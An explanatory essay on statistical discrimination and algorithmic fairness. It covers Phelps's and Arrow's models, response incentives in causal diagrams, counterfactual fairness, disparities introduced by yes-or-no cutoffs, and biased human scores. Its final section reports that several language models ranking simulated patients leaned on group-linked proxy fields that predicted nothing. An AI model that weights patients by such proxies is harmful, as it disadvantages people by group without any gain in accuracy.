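# Why reward-maximizing decision systems rationally condition on group membership

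## What statistical discrimination is and why an optimizer does it

Statistical discrimination means treating people differently by group because the decision-maker believes group membership predicts something relevant that nobody can observe directly. An employer that cannot tell how productive an applicant will be may rely on what it believes about people of the applicant's race, sex or age. The economist Edmund Phelps formally modeled the idea in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). Kenneth Arrow had reached it independently. Economists have since applied it to lending, policing, college admissions and health care, and it applies equally to people and computer programs that make such decisions.

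The theory needs only a goal and incomplete information. A reward-maximizing decision system is any person, firm or program that picks the action with the highest expected reward, where the reward might be profit, accuracy or the number of good hires. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, use one description for a hiring algorithm and for a calculating employer. Both succeed when they hire a qualified applicant or turn away an unqualified one, and fail otherwise. Neither can see qualification itself. They see a signal, which is an imperfect measurement of a person's quality, such as a test score, along with other facts about the applicant. Some of those facts are protected attributes: group characteristics, such as race or sex, on which law or policy restricts decisions. Others are proxies, meaning inputs that correlate with a protected attribute,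 as a home address often does with race. Through a proxy, a system can respond to the attribute without seeing it. (Phelps used the word the other way round: for him skin colour was the proxy, and it stood in for missing data about the worker.)

In an older theory, which Gary Becker published in 1957, employers treat groups unequally because they dislike hiring from some of them, and they will give up profit to avoid it. This is taste-based discrimination, which means treating people differently by group because the decision-maker prefers one group, regardless of what group membership predicts. Phelps meant his theory for employers with no such distaste. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out that better information about each applicant can reduce or end statistical discrimination but would not remove a pure taste. Competition should reduce taste-based discrimination,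 because prejudice costs employers money, but it doesn't put the same pressure on an employer who predicts well from group membership. The objective of a program trained to predict loan defaults includes no dislike of any group, although its training data may record the decisions of people who had such dislikes.

### Phelps's formula

Phelps starts with a traveller in a strange town who must choose between eating at the hotel and eating elsewhere. If finding out about restaurants takes time or money and the hotel's is usually the worse choice, always eating out is a sensible rule, even though it will sometimes be a mistake. An employer choosing among applicants is in much the same position, except that it also has a test score for each of them.

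Suppose that quality within each group follows a bell curve around the group's mean, and that a score equals true quality plus random noise that averages zero. The best estimate of an applicant's quality is then:

estimated quality = w × score + (1 − w) × group mean

w = skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance)

The skill variance measures how much people in the group differ in true skill, and the noise variance measures how much test scores differ from true skill. A perfect test has no noise, so w is 1 and the group mean drops out of the formula. If the test is very noisy, w is close to 0 and every applicant's estimate is close to the group mean, whatever they scored. In between, the formula pulls each score part of the way towards the mean of the applicant's group.

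Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, separate two ways in which this produces unequal treatment at equal scores. Here they are with a skill variance of 100 throughout:

| Case | Group | Group mean | Noise variance | w | Score → estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unequal means | First | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 60 → 55 |
| 1. Unequal means | Second | 40 | 100 | 0.5 | 60 → 50 |
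| 2. Unequal noise | First | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 70 → 60; 30 → 40 |
| 2. Unequal noise | Second | 50 | 300 | 0.25 | 70 → 55; 30 → 45 |

In Case 1, the second applicant's estimate is five points lower than the first's at every score, so the second applicant would need a 70 to match the first applicant's 60. The estimates are still right on average, because people from the second group who score 60 have an average quality of 50. But someone from that group whose true quality is 60 scores 60 on average and so gets an average estimate of 50, while an equally able person from the first group gets 55. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, recognized both facts but declined to call the result economic discrimination, because pay follows expected productivity. By their definition, equal pay for equal scores would shortchange the more productive group.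 They also called the inequality "profoundly disturbing". Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, explains the disagreement as a difference in definitions. Discrimination at the individual level means treating two people with the same signal differently, which happens in Case 1. Discrimination at the group level means different average pay for groups with the same distribution of productivity, which cannot happen in Case 1 because its groups' distributions differ.

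Case 2 is less intuitive because the groups are equally good. The test measures one group less accurately, so a rational employer gives that group's scores less weight. This hurts the group's high scorers and helps its low scorers. The average estimate is 50 in both groups, so if pay equals the estimate, average pay is also the same.

That balance disappears once the employer hires only from the top. Suppose it takes applicants with an estimate of at least 60. Members of the first group then need a score of 70, which about 8% reach, and members of the second need a 90, which about 2% reach. Aigner and Cain describe the extreme case, where the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other. An employer that wants only above-average workers then hires half of the first group and nobody from the second. An employer that wants only to screen out the very worst workers would hire more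 of the badly measured group. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness*, argue that if two groups have the same distribution of skill but their observable traits reveal it differently, there is always some type of firm that will pay them differently on average.

In Phelps's own second case, skill itself varies more among black applicants, which makes their high scores more credible. He added unequal noise only as a further case. Aigner and Cain thought unequal noise was the more realistic assumption, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college admission test, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white ones. But they did not think either version explained much of the real labour market. Case 2 implies that low-scoring black workers should earn more than white workers with the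 same scores, and they knew of no data showing this.

### When a group label is worth using

To use a group label, an optimizer must have the label or be able to infer it from other inputs. The label must still predict the reward after the optimizer has accounted for those inputs, and it must change some decision. A difference in group averages is neither necessary nor sufficient for an optimizer to use the label.

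The second condition rules out many apparent uses of group labels. In Patty and Penn's example, a skill correlates with gender, but the correlation disappears after controlling for education and physical ability, so a firm that already knows those things learns nothing more from an applicant's sex. In Case 2, by contrast, the label helps even though the group averages are equal.

The third condition fails more often than one might expect. In Phelps's simplest market every worker has a job and receives the estimate as a wage. Fang and Moro point out that a ban on using race would leave total output there exactly as it was, because the label only moves pay from some workers to others. Once there are two kinds of job and the firm has to match people to them, the label affects who goes where, and a ban produces more mismatches. (Work on causal models has a stricter version of this condition,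 the response incentive, which a variable has when every optimal policy changes its decision in some circumstances if that variable changes.)

When all three conditions hold, using the label increases the expected reward. Suppose an employer gains an applicant's quality minus 52 from each hire, and that half the people who score 60 come from each group of Case 1. Their average quality is 52.5, so without the label the employer hires them all and gains 0.5 per applicant. With the label, it hires only the first group and gains 3 per hire, or 1.5 per applicant. If it gained quality minus 48 instead, it would hire both groups with or without the label, so the label would not increase its gain at that score.

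It would never be worth less than nothing, and the reason is simple. A decision-maker who receives an extra fact can always ignore it and act as before, so the best policy with the fact does at least as well as the best policy without it. In symbols, for people with the same score:

average over groups of [best reward for that group] ≥ best reward from one action for all groups

The two sides are equal when some single action is best for every group. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the general statement, a simple case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. The gap between the two sides, averaged over everything else the decision-maker sees, is the value of information, which is the extra reward a decision-maker could earn by observing a variable before deciding. A group-blind rule, which does not take the protected attribute as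 an input, loses whatever part of that value it cannot recover through proxies. This assumes that observing and using group membership does not itself reduce the reward. If using it brings a fine, the fine should be counted in the reward.

The argument also rests on two assumptions. One is that the decision-maker's beliefs are correct. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information for an agent that knows the true probabilities. Suppose the employer above is wrong about the second group, whose mean is really 50. Members of that group who score 60 are then worth 55, and the employer loses 3 on each one it turns away. If the group label had been hidden, the employer would have hired everyone and doubled its gain, despite its false belief.

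The other assumption is that the population is fixed, so its quality does not depend on how the system treats it. In fact, people make investments to become qualified, such as study, training or effort. Fang and Moro describe a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers choose how much to train before they meet an employer of the Case 2 kind. Each additional point of true quality raises a worker's expected pay by w points, so w is also the return on training. With the numbers in the table, the badly measured group gets half the return and trains half as much, so two groups that began with the same abilities end up with different average skill. In that model, a ban on using race makes the economy more efficient, because the favoured group trains so much that additional training would take less effort in the other group. Lundberg and Startz warned that the result is not robust,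 but it still shows that using free information can do harm once people respond to its use.

In Arrow's 1973 model, the groups start out identical, even in how accurately employers can measure them, and the decisions of employers and workers produce the gap. A firm must pay to find out whether a worker can do a skilled job, and it recovers that cost from the workers who turn out to be skilled. When a smaller share of a group is skilled, each skilled worker has to cover the cost of more failed checks, so the firm can offer that group only a lower wage. The lower wage gives its members less reason to acquire the skill, which keeps the share small. The employer's belief that fewer of them are skilled is then accurate, but only because people have responded to it. Unlike the group difference in Phelps's model, which is taken as given, this gap could disappear if employers and workers came to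 expect better of each other.

### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

Phelps's formula produces an estimate even when the group mean it uses is wrong. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, therefore distinguish accurate from inaccurate belief-based discrimination. They call it inaccurate when the decision-maker is wrong about any group's average, its spread or the precision of its signals, and accurate otherwise.

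Statistical discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs can persist because an employer who has stopped hiring a group gets no evidence that it was wrong about that group. Aigner and Cain dismissed this kind of discrimination, arguing that employers who misjudge a group will overpay some workers and underpay others, and that competitors who judge better will drive them out. Their argument is fair where mistakes become apparent.

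To an outside observer, a false belief about a group also looks the same as prejudice. Suppose two groups both average 50, and two employers each offer 55 to someone from the first group who scored 60, but 50 to someone from the second group with the same score. One employer wrongly believes that the second group averages 40, while the other knows the true average but deducts five points out of dislike. A researcher who assumes that both employers' beliefs are accurate will attribute their identical offers to prejudice.

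Bohren and colleagues showed the same thing in a hiring experiment. Workers answered a set of questions. Employers then saw 20 profiles, which listed country, gender and age alongside details such as favourite drinks and films, and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men. The Americans had done at least as well as the Indians, so the standard test would have found a prejudice against Americans. But when asked, the employers said they expected the Americans to have done much worse. When the researchers gave them the true averages, the employers moved their offers in the right direction. Bohren and colleagues also found 105 papers testing for discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018, and only seven of them tested whether beliefs were wrong.

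Even with accurate beliefs, "rational" here means only that a choice maximizes the decision-maker's reward, not that it is fair. Phelps himself wrote that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". Onuchic warns against the cynical reading of Phelps's model that the discrimination is efficient and so not worth fighting. She points out that employers can often choose how they measure people, and that in Arrow's version the outcome is inefficient. A rational choice can also be illegal. Patty and Penn note that an American firm may base hiring on education but not on gender, even where both correlate with skill. US law allows some statistical discrimination in other contexts, according to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness*, but the decision-maker has to prove that decisions made without the group information would be statistically worse.

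## Two predictors of student results and their incentive to respond to race or gender

Suppose a university predicts its applicants' grades with a program that isn't given their race. If race affects which high schools the applicants attended, and the program is given the schools, its predictions will still depend on race. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to detect this before anyone builds the program, using only a diagram of what affects what. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of diagram for a music course in which men and women do equally well but the best available predictor favours men. Because both examples are invented, we can calculate exactly what the best predictor would do and how much worse its predictions would be if it were changed.

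### Testing a diagram for a response incentive

A causal influence diagram is a set of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, and the arrows never lead round in a circle. One variable is the decision, and another is the reward that the decision-maker tries to maximize. An arrow into the decision means that the decision-maker observes that variable before deciding. Everitt and colleagues draw the university's problem like this:

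- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the reward. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their university grade. The program's inputs include the school and the student's gender but not race. Gender has no effect on grades among these imaginary students. The diagram contains no numbers, so it doesn't specify how much the schools differ in quality or how many students of each race attend each one.

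The university wants to know whether race or gender has a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy responds to it. A policy is a rule that turns observations into decisions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward. The definition requires every optimal policy to respond because two decisions can earn the same reward. One optimal policy might then use gender to choose between them, but another could choose at random, so the reward creates no incentive to use gender.

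The first of two steps in testing for a response incentive is to delete every input that adds nothing given the others. An input adds nothing if it can carry no information about the reward once the decision and the other inputs are held fixed. The rule for checking this is d-separation, which treats the diagram as a network of routes along which information can travel in either direction. Observing the middle variable in a chain, or a common cause of two variables, blocks the route through it. For example, someone who already knows the quality of a student's education learns nothing more about the grade from the name of the school. A route through a common effect of two variables is blocked until someone observes that effect or something it influences further down.

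In the grade diagram, gender's only arrow goes to the predicted grade. With the predicted grade held fixed, gender has no path to accuracy, so step one deletes its arrow. The school's arrow stays because the school has another path to accuracy, through education and the actual grade, and nothing the program observes blocks it.

The second step is to look for a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, from the attribute to the decision in what remains of the diagram. Race has the path race → high school → predicted grade, but gender no longer has one. So, according to the diagram, a response incentive is possible on race but not on gender.

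Everitt and colleagues proved that no test using the diagram alone could do better. If there is no path, at least one optimal policy ignores the attribute, because a system can always earn the maximum reward using only the inputs left after step one, none of which the attribute affects. If there is a path, some choice of numbers that fits the diagram makes every optimal policy respond to the attribute.

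### Counterfactual fairness and the value of seeing race

A response incentive matters for fairness because of a definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for someone who belongs to group a:

P(decision if the group had been a′ | inputs, a) = P(actual decision | inputs, a)

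The imagined alternative changes the student's race and everything it affects, including their school and education, not just the race field on a form.

Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Where race has one and a university rewards its program only for accuracy, every program that maximizes accuracy will be counterfactually unfair with respect to race. Gender has no response incentive, but it has an arrow to the predicted grade in the original diagram, so a badly trained program could still predict lower grades for women because of their gender. Doing so would not improve its accuracy, and better training should remove the effect, though it would not remove the response to race.

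The program has an incentive to respond to race even though race has no value of information here, meaning that seeing it would not improve the predictions. You can check a variable's value of information on a diagram by adding an arrow from the variable to the decision and seeing whether step one removes it. Step one would remove an arrow from race, because race affects the grade only through the school, which the program already knows. The predictions still respond to race because race affects the school. A designer who checked only whether the program would use a race field if it had one would wrongly conclude that race makes no difference.

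### What it costs to hide the school

The remedy Everitt and colleagues describe is to withhold each student's high school from the program. To quantify the downside, suppose there are two equally large schools. Northside's students average 70 at university and Southside's average 60. There are also two equally large racial groups, and 80% of group A but 20% of group B went to Northside.

If the program's reward penalizes the squared difference between predicted and actual grades, its best prediction is the average grade for people with the same inputs. It predicts 70 for everyone from Northside and 60 for everyone from Southside. The average prediction is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 for group A and 62 for group B, the same 6-point gap as in actual grades.

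Without the school as an input, the best prediction is 65 for everyone. This closes the gap in predictions, but each prediction is 5 points from the average at the student's school, so the average squared error rises by 5² = 25.

Hiding the school removes the response incentive on race but gives race a positive value of information. A program that saw race but not school would predict 68 for group A and 62 for group B. Each prediction would move 3 points from 65, which recovers 3² = 9 of the 25 and restores the entire 6-point gap. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system can get information about race without anyone intending it, through another input that correlates with race.

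| What the program uses | Predictions | Extra squared error | Gap between group averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School | 70 or 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Race | 68 or 62 | 16 | 6 |
| School, corrected for race | A: 67 or 57; B: 73 or 63 | 9 | 0 |
| Neither | 65 | 25 | 0 |

The corrected predictor in the third row closes the gap with less added error than hiding the school does. Hiding the school adds 25, of which only 9 comes from the difference between the groups. The other 16 comes from losing information about differences between students of the same group who went to different schools. A program given both school and race can subtract 3 points from each prediction for group A and add 3 to each prediction for group B, which equalizes the averages and adds only 9 to the error.

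The corrected predictor gives two Northside students different predictions because of their race, which the law may forbid. It also isn't counterfactually fair. A group A student from Northside gets 67, but if her race had been different she would have got 73 or 63, depending on which school she then attended.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate trade-offs like these for each causal path from an attribute to a prediction. They divide the reduction in the gap by the increase in the error, so hiding the school would score 6/25, or 0.24 points per unit of squared error. In one application, they used 2018 US census data to imagine a tool for setting the salaries of new government employees. Removing the effect of gender that runs through education, family status and type of work reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect of gender reduced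 the gap substantially with a small loss of accuracy.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, although other researchers have found the trade-off negligible or absent. They attribute much of the disagreement to different definitions of fairness. Studies that find no trade-off often define fairness as equal error rates, which a perfect predictor satisfies because it makes no errors. But a perfect predictor of grades would still predict a 6-point gap between groups A and B, so closing that gap would make the predictions less accurate.

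### A music test that is less accurate for women

The grade predictor reproduces a gap that already exists in the grades. Ashurst and colleagues ask when an optimal predictor adds to the gap in the results it learns from, or creates one where there was none. Their measure, which they call introduced total variation, is a form of introduced disparity:

introduced disparity = size of the gap in average predictions − size of the gap in average results

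In their example, a program predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from the result of an initial test. Half of the students are women, and half of each sex have high musical aptitude. For both sexes, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass the final test, so half of the men and half of the women pass. The initial test is less fair, because all high-aptitude men pass it but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of each sex pass it.

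The program cannot see aptitude. Its best predictions under squared error, with and without gender as an input, follow from those probabilities:

| Initial test | Gender | Gender hidden | Gender supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | Man | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Passed | Woman | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Failed | Man | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Failed | Woman | 0.095 | 0.136 |

(The published table gives 0.01 for men who fail the initial test. This must be a mistake. Every high-aptitude man passes, so a man who fails has low aptitude, and 5% of low-aptitude students pass the final test. With 0.01 the men's average prediction would be about 0.48, although half of them pass.)

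When gender is hidden, men and women with the same initial result get the same prediction. But 52.5% of men pass the initial test and only 47.5% of women do, so the average prediction is 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women. The program has introduced a gap of about 0.04 that does not exist in the final results. When gender is supplied, both averages are exactly 0.5.

The diagram explains why gender helps here:

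- gender → initial test ← aptitude → final result
- initial test → predicted result

Gender and aptitude are unrelated, but both affect the result of the initial test, so once that result is known, each gives information about the other. A man who fails must have low aptitude, while a woman who fails may have high aptitude that the test missed. Without data on gender, the program can't distinguish a man's failure from a woman's.

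Ashurst and colleagues proved a general version of this for squared error, cross-entropy (another common training objective) and any other loss for which the best prediction is the average result given the inputs. With such a loss, a predictor can have an incentive to introduce disparity only if the attribute is not among its inputs and adding it could improve the predictions. Supplying the attribute always removes the incentive, because a prediction that is right on average for women with each combination of inputs is also right on average for women as a whole.

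Giving the program students' gender helps individual women much less than the group averages suggest. The average prediction for high-aptitude women rises from 0.824 to 0.826, still far below the 0.907 for high-aptitude men. Most of the change happens among low-aptitude students, where the women's average rises from 0.14 to 0.17 and the men's falls from 0.14 to 0.09. The program gives women's test results less weight, which hurts women who pass and helps those who fail, much as Phelps's formula does when a test is noisier for one group. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that high-aptitude women who passed the initial test may think this unfair.

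It also doesn't make the predictor counterfactually fair. A high-aptitude woman who fails the initial test gets 0.136, but if she had been a man, she would have passed and got 0.907. The response incentive on gender remains after the gap has gone because gender still affects the initial test, which is still useful.

The improvement in accuracy is also tiny. Supplying gender lowers the average squared error by about 1%, from 0.0860 to 0.0851. A developer who dropped gender because it barely improved the predictions would introduce the 4-point gap.

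### Yes-or-no decisions

Supplying gender works because the music program can output any number between 0 and 1. If it had to answer "pass" or "fail" instead, and were rewarded for each correct answer, it would predict a pass for everyone whose chance of passing is above one half, which means everyone who passed the initial test. The gap would then be 0.05 (52.5% against 47.5%), and supplying gender would not change it, because none of the four predictions would cross one half.

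Such decisions can greatly enlarge a small difference. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, job applicants take a hiring test, and a program predicts their results from their degrees. The pass rate is 51% for applicants with a maths degree and 49% for those with a statistics degree. Among men, 80% studied maths and 20% studied statistics, while the shares are reversed among women. Men therefore pass at a rate of 50.6% and women at 49.4%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

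A program that reports probabilities under squared error gives 0.51 to mathematicians and 0.49 to statisticians, so the gap between its average predictions for men and women is also 0.012. A program that must accept or reject each student maximizes its correct answers by accepting every mathematician and rejecting every statistician. It accepts 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6, which is fifty times as large. It is right 51% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored the degree.

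One remedy that Ashurst and colleagues mention is to accept each applicant at random, with the predicted probability. This keeps the gap at 0.012 but lowers the share of correct decisions to 50.02%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Applicants with identical records may also get different answers.

*Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) divides a gap between groups into the part that comes from real outcomes and the part that comes from a cutoff. In its simplest example, a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men trains a program on its past decisions and accepts anyone who scores at least one half, so it now hires no women and every man. Of this 100-point gap, 2 points come from the old decisions and 98 from the cutoff. A cutoff can also shrink a gap. If one group scored 0.6 and the other 0.9, everyone would be accepted.

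They found the same effect in data on reoffending from Broward County, Florida, where converting risk scores into yes-or-no predictions with a 50% cutoff enlarged the differences between white and non-white people. They propose that regulators treat differences in the scores separately from the enlargement caused by the cutoff. When a firm has a good business reason to use an input that correlates with race, a "weak" version of the justification would let its scores reflect a real difference between groups but would not let the cutoff enlarge it. A "strong" version would allow both.

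### Biased human scores as the reward

In the examples so far, the results that the program learns to predict are accurate. Many programs learn instead from human judgements, so the reward itself may be biased.

Ashurst and colleagues imagine a program that scores job applications by predicting the scores that human reviewers would give. The reviewers give a 5 for either a maths or a statistics degree, then add a point if the applicant is a man and subtract one if she is a woman. The program's only input is the degree. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. The average human score is therefore 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians, and predicting these averages minimizes the program's squared error.

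The program has learned to penalize statistics degrees because most of the people who take them are women. It also penalizes men with these degrees, giving them 4.4 where the human reviewers would have given them 6.

If the two degrees are equally popular, the program narrows the average gap between men and women from 2 points in the human scores to 0.72 in its predictions. Ashurst and colleagues also compare the effects of gender one path at a time, because a smaller average gap can hide a new effect. The effect through the degree was zero in the human scores and is 0.72 in the predictions. Anyone who looked only at the program might consider this path fair, since a degree is reasonable to consider when hiring.

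Letting the program see gender, the remedy for the music test, would make matters worse here. The program would give every man a 6 and every woman a 4, matching the reviewers' bias exactly. It would introduce no disparity, but only because the disparity was already in its reward. Supplying the attribute makes sense when an input is biased and the results are right, but it helps the program reproduce the bias when the results themselves are biased.

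The program can also give the degree too much weight when the reviewers are fair. Suppose the reviewers reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men, but the program has no data on it. The program then applies the same penalty to the statistics degree, this time because the degree is a sign of less coding experience. The natural remedy is to include coding experience in the program's inputs, after which the degree adds nothing to its predictions.

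### What the diagrams leave out

Because a diagram has no numbers, Ashurst and colleagues note, "incentives can only be excluded, not confirmed". If Northside and Southside students both averaged 65, the grade diagram would look the same and race would still have a path to the prediction, but an optimal program would gain no accuracy by using the school. To estimate how often a possible incentive is real, Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables. Of 1,000 models whose diagrams allowed introduced disparity under yes-or-no predictions, 20% had more than 0.01 of it. Of another 1,000 whose diagrams allowed it under losses such as squared error, 16% did. Because the models were random, these shares are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice.

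For the same reason, a diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. The 6-point gap and the cost of 25 came from the school averages and attendance figures, and different figures would have changed them.

Leaving an arrow out of the diagram can also lead to a wrong conclusion. If gender did affect grades, say through the choice of course, deleting gender's arrow in step one would have been a mistake. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers know some of the arrows for certain, because they choose the program's inputs and its objective. But the arrows between race, schooling and grades have to be established from evidence. The results also concern optimal policies, and a real program with little training data may respond to gender by accident.

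Finally, the grade diagram represents a fixed population, with no arrow from the predictions back to schools or education. If families learned that the university favoured Northside, they might compete harder for places there, and Southside students who expected a low prediction whatever they did might study less. The workers in Lundberg and Startz's model similarly change how much they train. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that relationships that change over time are difficult to represent in causal diagrams.

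### Is it unfair to respond to school quality?

The test shows that the grade predictor has an incentive to respond to race, but not whether that is wrong. One defence is that Northside students do get higher grades, and the predictions are right on average for each race at each school. Critics can object that race affected which school the students attended, and that the program turns this disadvantage into a lower chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness supports the objection because it counts every effect of race on the decision, direct or indirect.

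Statisticians faced a similar question in the 1970s, when the University of California, Berkeley, was accused of bias against women in graduate admissions. Their analysis treated a direct effect of sex on admission as unfair, but an effect through the applicant's choice of department as fair. Counterfactual fairness treats both as unfair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if sex and admission have no hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness would require the university to admit men and women at the same overall rate. The university could fail that standard even if every department treated the sexes equally, because women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

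*Path-specific* fairness is the usual reply. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) defines a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair paths only. In the grade diagram, race reaches the prediction by a single path, so the verdict depends on whether that path is considered fair. A university that considers school quality fair to use can keep its predictor and the 6-point gap, while one that considers it unfair has to remove the whole effect. The penalized statistics degree is a reason for caution in calling a path fair. If the university's own markers were biased against group B, that bias would lower Southside's average and, through it, the predictions for Southside's students.

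A more detailed diagram could separate good teaching from other advantages. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) draws one for college admissions, in which race affects educational opportunities. These opportunities raise admission test scores both by improving students' real preparation and directly, for instance through test coaching. A college might accept the effect of preparation and reject the effect of coaching. But it sees only race and the test score, and the paper proves that in this example the only rule that removes the coaching effect is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance.

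The grade predictor illustrates the argument more simply. Suppose a counterfactually fair program gives its highest prediction to group A students from Northside. If their race had been different, some would still have gone to Northside and others would have gone to Southside. For their average prediction to stay the same, group B students from both schools must also get the highest prediction, because an average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. Group A students from Southside must then get it too, because their counterparts in group B all do. So everyone gets the same prediction, which is 65, as with the program that isn't given the school.

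Nilforoshan and colleagues also object to the results of such rules. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, for every policy that satisfied a causal definition of fairness, another produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. They prove that this happens for almost every distribution of applicants, if decision-makers value graduation and differ only in how much they value diversity. Their argument is strongest for a college that cares about those two outcomes, and weaker for someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect a decision by certain routes, whatever the outcome.

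The lottery depends on race affecting people in irregular ways. If being in group B lowered every student's test score by the same fixed amount, a college could add that amount back and admit by the corrected score, and the result would be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such regularity exceptional. Silva, a co-author of the original definition, agrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that such assumptions are strong and that even experiments can't fully test them.

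Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, which requires decisions to have the same distribution in every group. In his reply, Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest diagrams, but not the reverse. A college could rank each student only against others of the same race, which would give every group the same distribution of ranks. But a student at the top of one group might have been in the middle of the other had her race been different, and we can't tell from any data whether that is so.

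Silva gives more weight to the objection that ignoring a disadvantage may not help the applicant. A student whose schooling left her badly prepared may be admitted on a more generous prediction and then struggle for the same reasons that lowered her expected grade. He replies that this argument for rejecting her assumes she alone will bear the burden of failure. A university could share that burden, for example by making it easy for struggling students to transfer to a course that suits them better.

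## Language models ranking patients by fields linked to race

The grade and music predictors were assumed to be optimal. Language models learn mainly by predicting text and are not necessarily optimal. People now ask them to rank patients and score job applicants without first training them on the outcomes of such cases. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek), Qwen3.7-max (Alibaba) and GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) use group-linked information as a good predictor would. All four relied heavily on fields that predicted nothing, and they relied hardly any more on the same fields once those fields became predictive.

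### Measuring reliance against the evidence

In each prompt, the model must choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. In the main version, each patient has twelve numeric fields. Eight always help determine the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two hidden groups. These groups stand in for an attribute such as race and are never mentioned in the prompt. Wu and Xiao control how much the proxies add to true risk, which can be zero. Before choosing, the model receives data on eighty other patients, including their risk scores, from which it could work out how much each field matters.

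To measure reliance, Wu and Xiao take one patient in each pair, the target, and replace her proxy values with those she would have had in the other group. Nothing else about either patient changes. Over 99 pairs, each shown in both orders, they calculate:

reliance = % of choices for the target with the higher group's values − % with the lower group's values

They then make the same replacements for two benchmarks. One is the true rule that generated the patients' risk. The other is a Bayesian linear regression, which starts with a rough guess about each field's weight and revises it using the same eighty examples. The regression is the fairer benchmark, because eighty noisy risk scores aren't enough to determine the true rule exactly. It still has an advantage over the language models, since Wu and Xiao build in the noise level of the scores and the fact that risk is a weighted sum of the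 fields.

Reliance is *excessive* if the model relies on the proxies more than the benchmark does, *insufficient* if it relies on them less, and *warranted* if the two match. Wu and Xiao report an excess or a shortfall only when the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Otherwise they report no clear difference, which is a weaker claim than that the reliance is warranted.

### Reliance that barely follows the evidence

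The table shows reliance, in percentage points, as Wu and Xiao made the proxies more predictive. The proxies are useless in the top row and account for about a third of the variation in true risk in the bottom row.

| True rule | Regression | Sonnet | DeepSeek | Qwen | GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 29 |
| 6 | 4 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| 17 | 13 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 32 |
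| 27 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 30 | 32 |

In the top row, the target is always the patient at higher risk, so reliance is how much less often a model picks the sicker patient when she has the lower group's values. For Sonnet, the difference was 21 percentage points. The hidden group has no response incentive in this row, because an optimal policy would ignore the proxies.

Wu and Xiao summarize the columns by fitting a line:

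model's reliance = constant + slope × regression's reliance

A slope of 1 would mean that the model adjusts as much as the regression does, and a slope of 0 would mean that it doesn't adjust at all. The slope was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) when pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, and over two sets of field names. GPT's answers vary from run to run, so Wu and Xiao later measured it twice more at each level. Its average reliance was then 21, 26, 31 and 28 points, which gives a slope of 0.28 (0.05 to 0.53). GPT may therefore adjust about a quarter as much as the regression, which is more than the other models do but still far too little.

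The models can ignore a useless field when they are told the scoring rule. Wu and Xiao stated the rule in the prompt for a simpler version with six fields, and Sonnet made almost no mistakes and did not rely on the proxies. The models have difficulty learning the rule from examples. In the top row of the table, the four models misranked between 30% and 38% of the pairs, while the regression misranked 2%.

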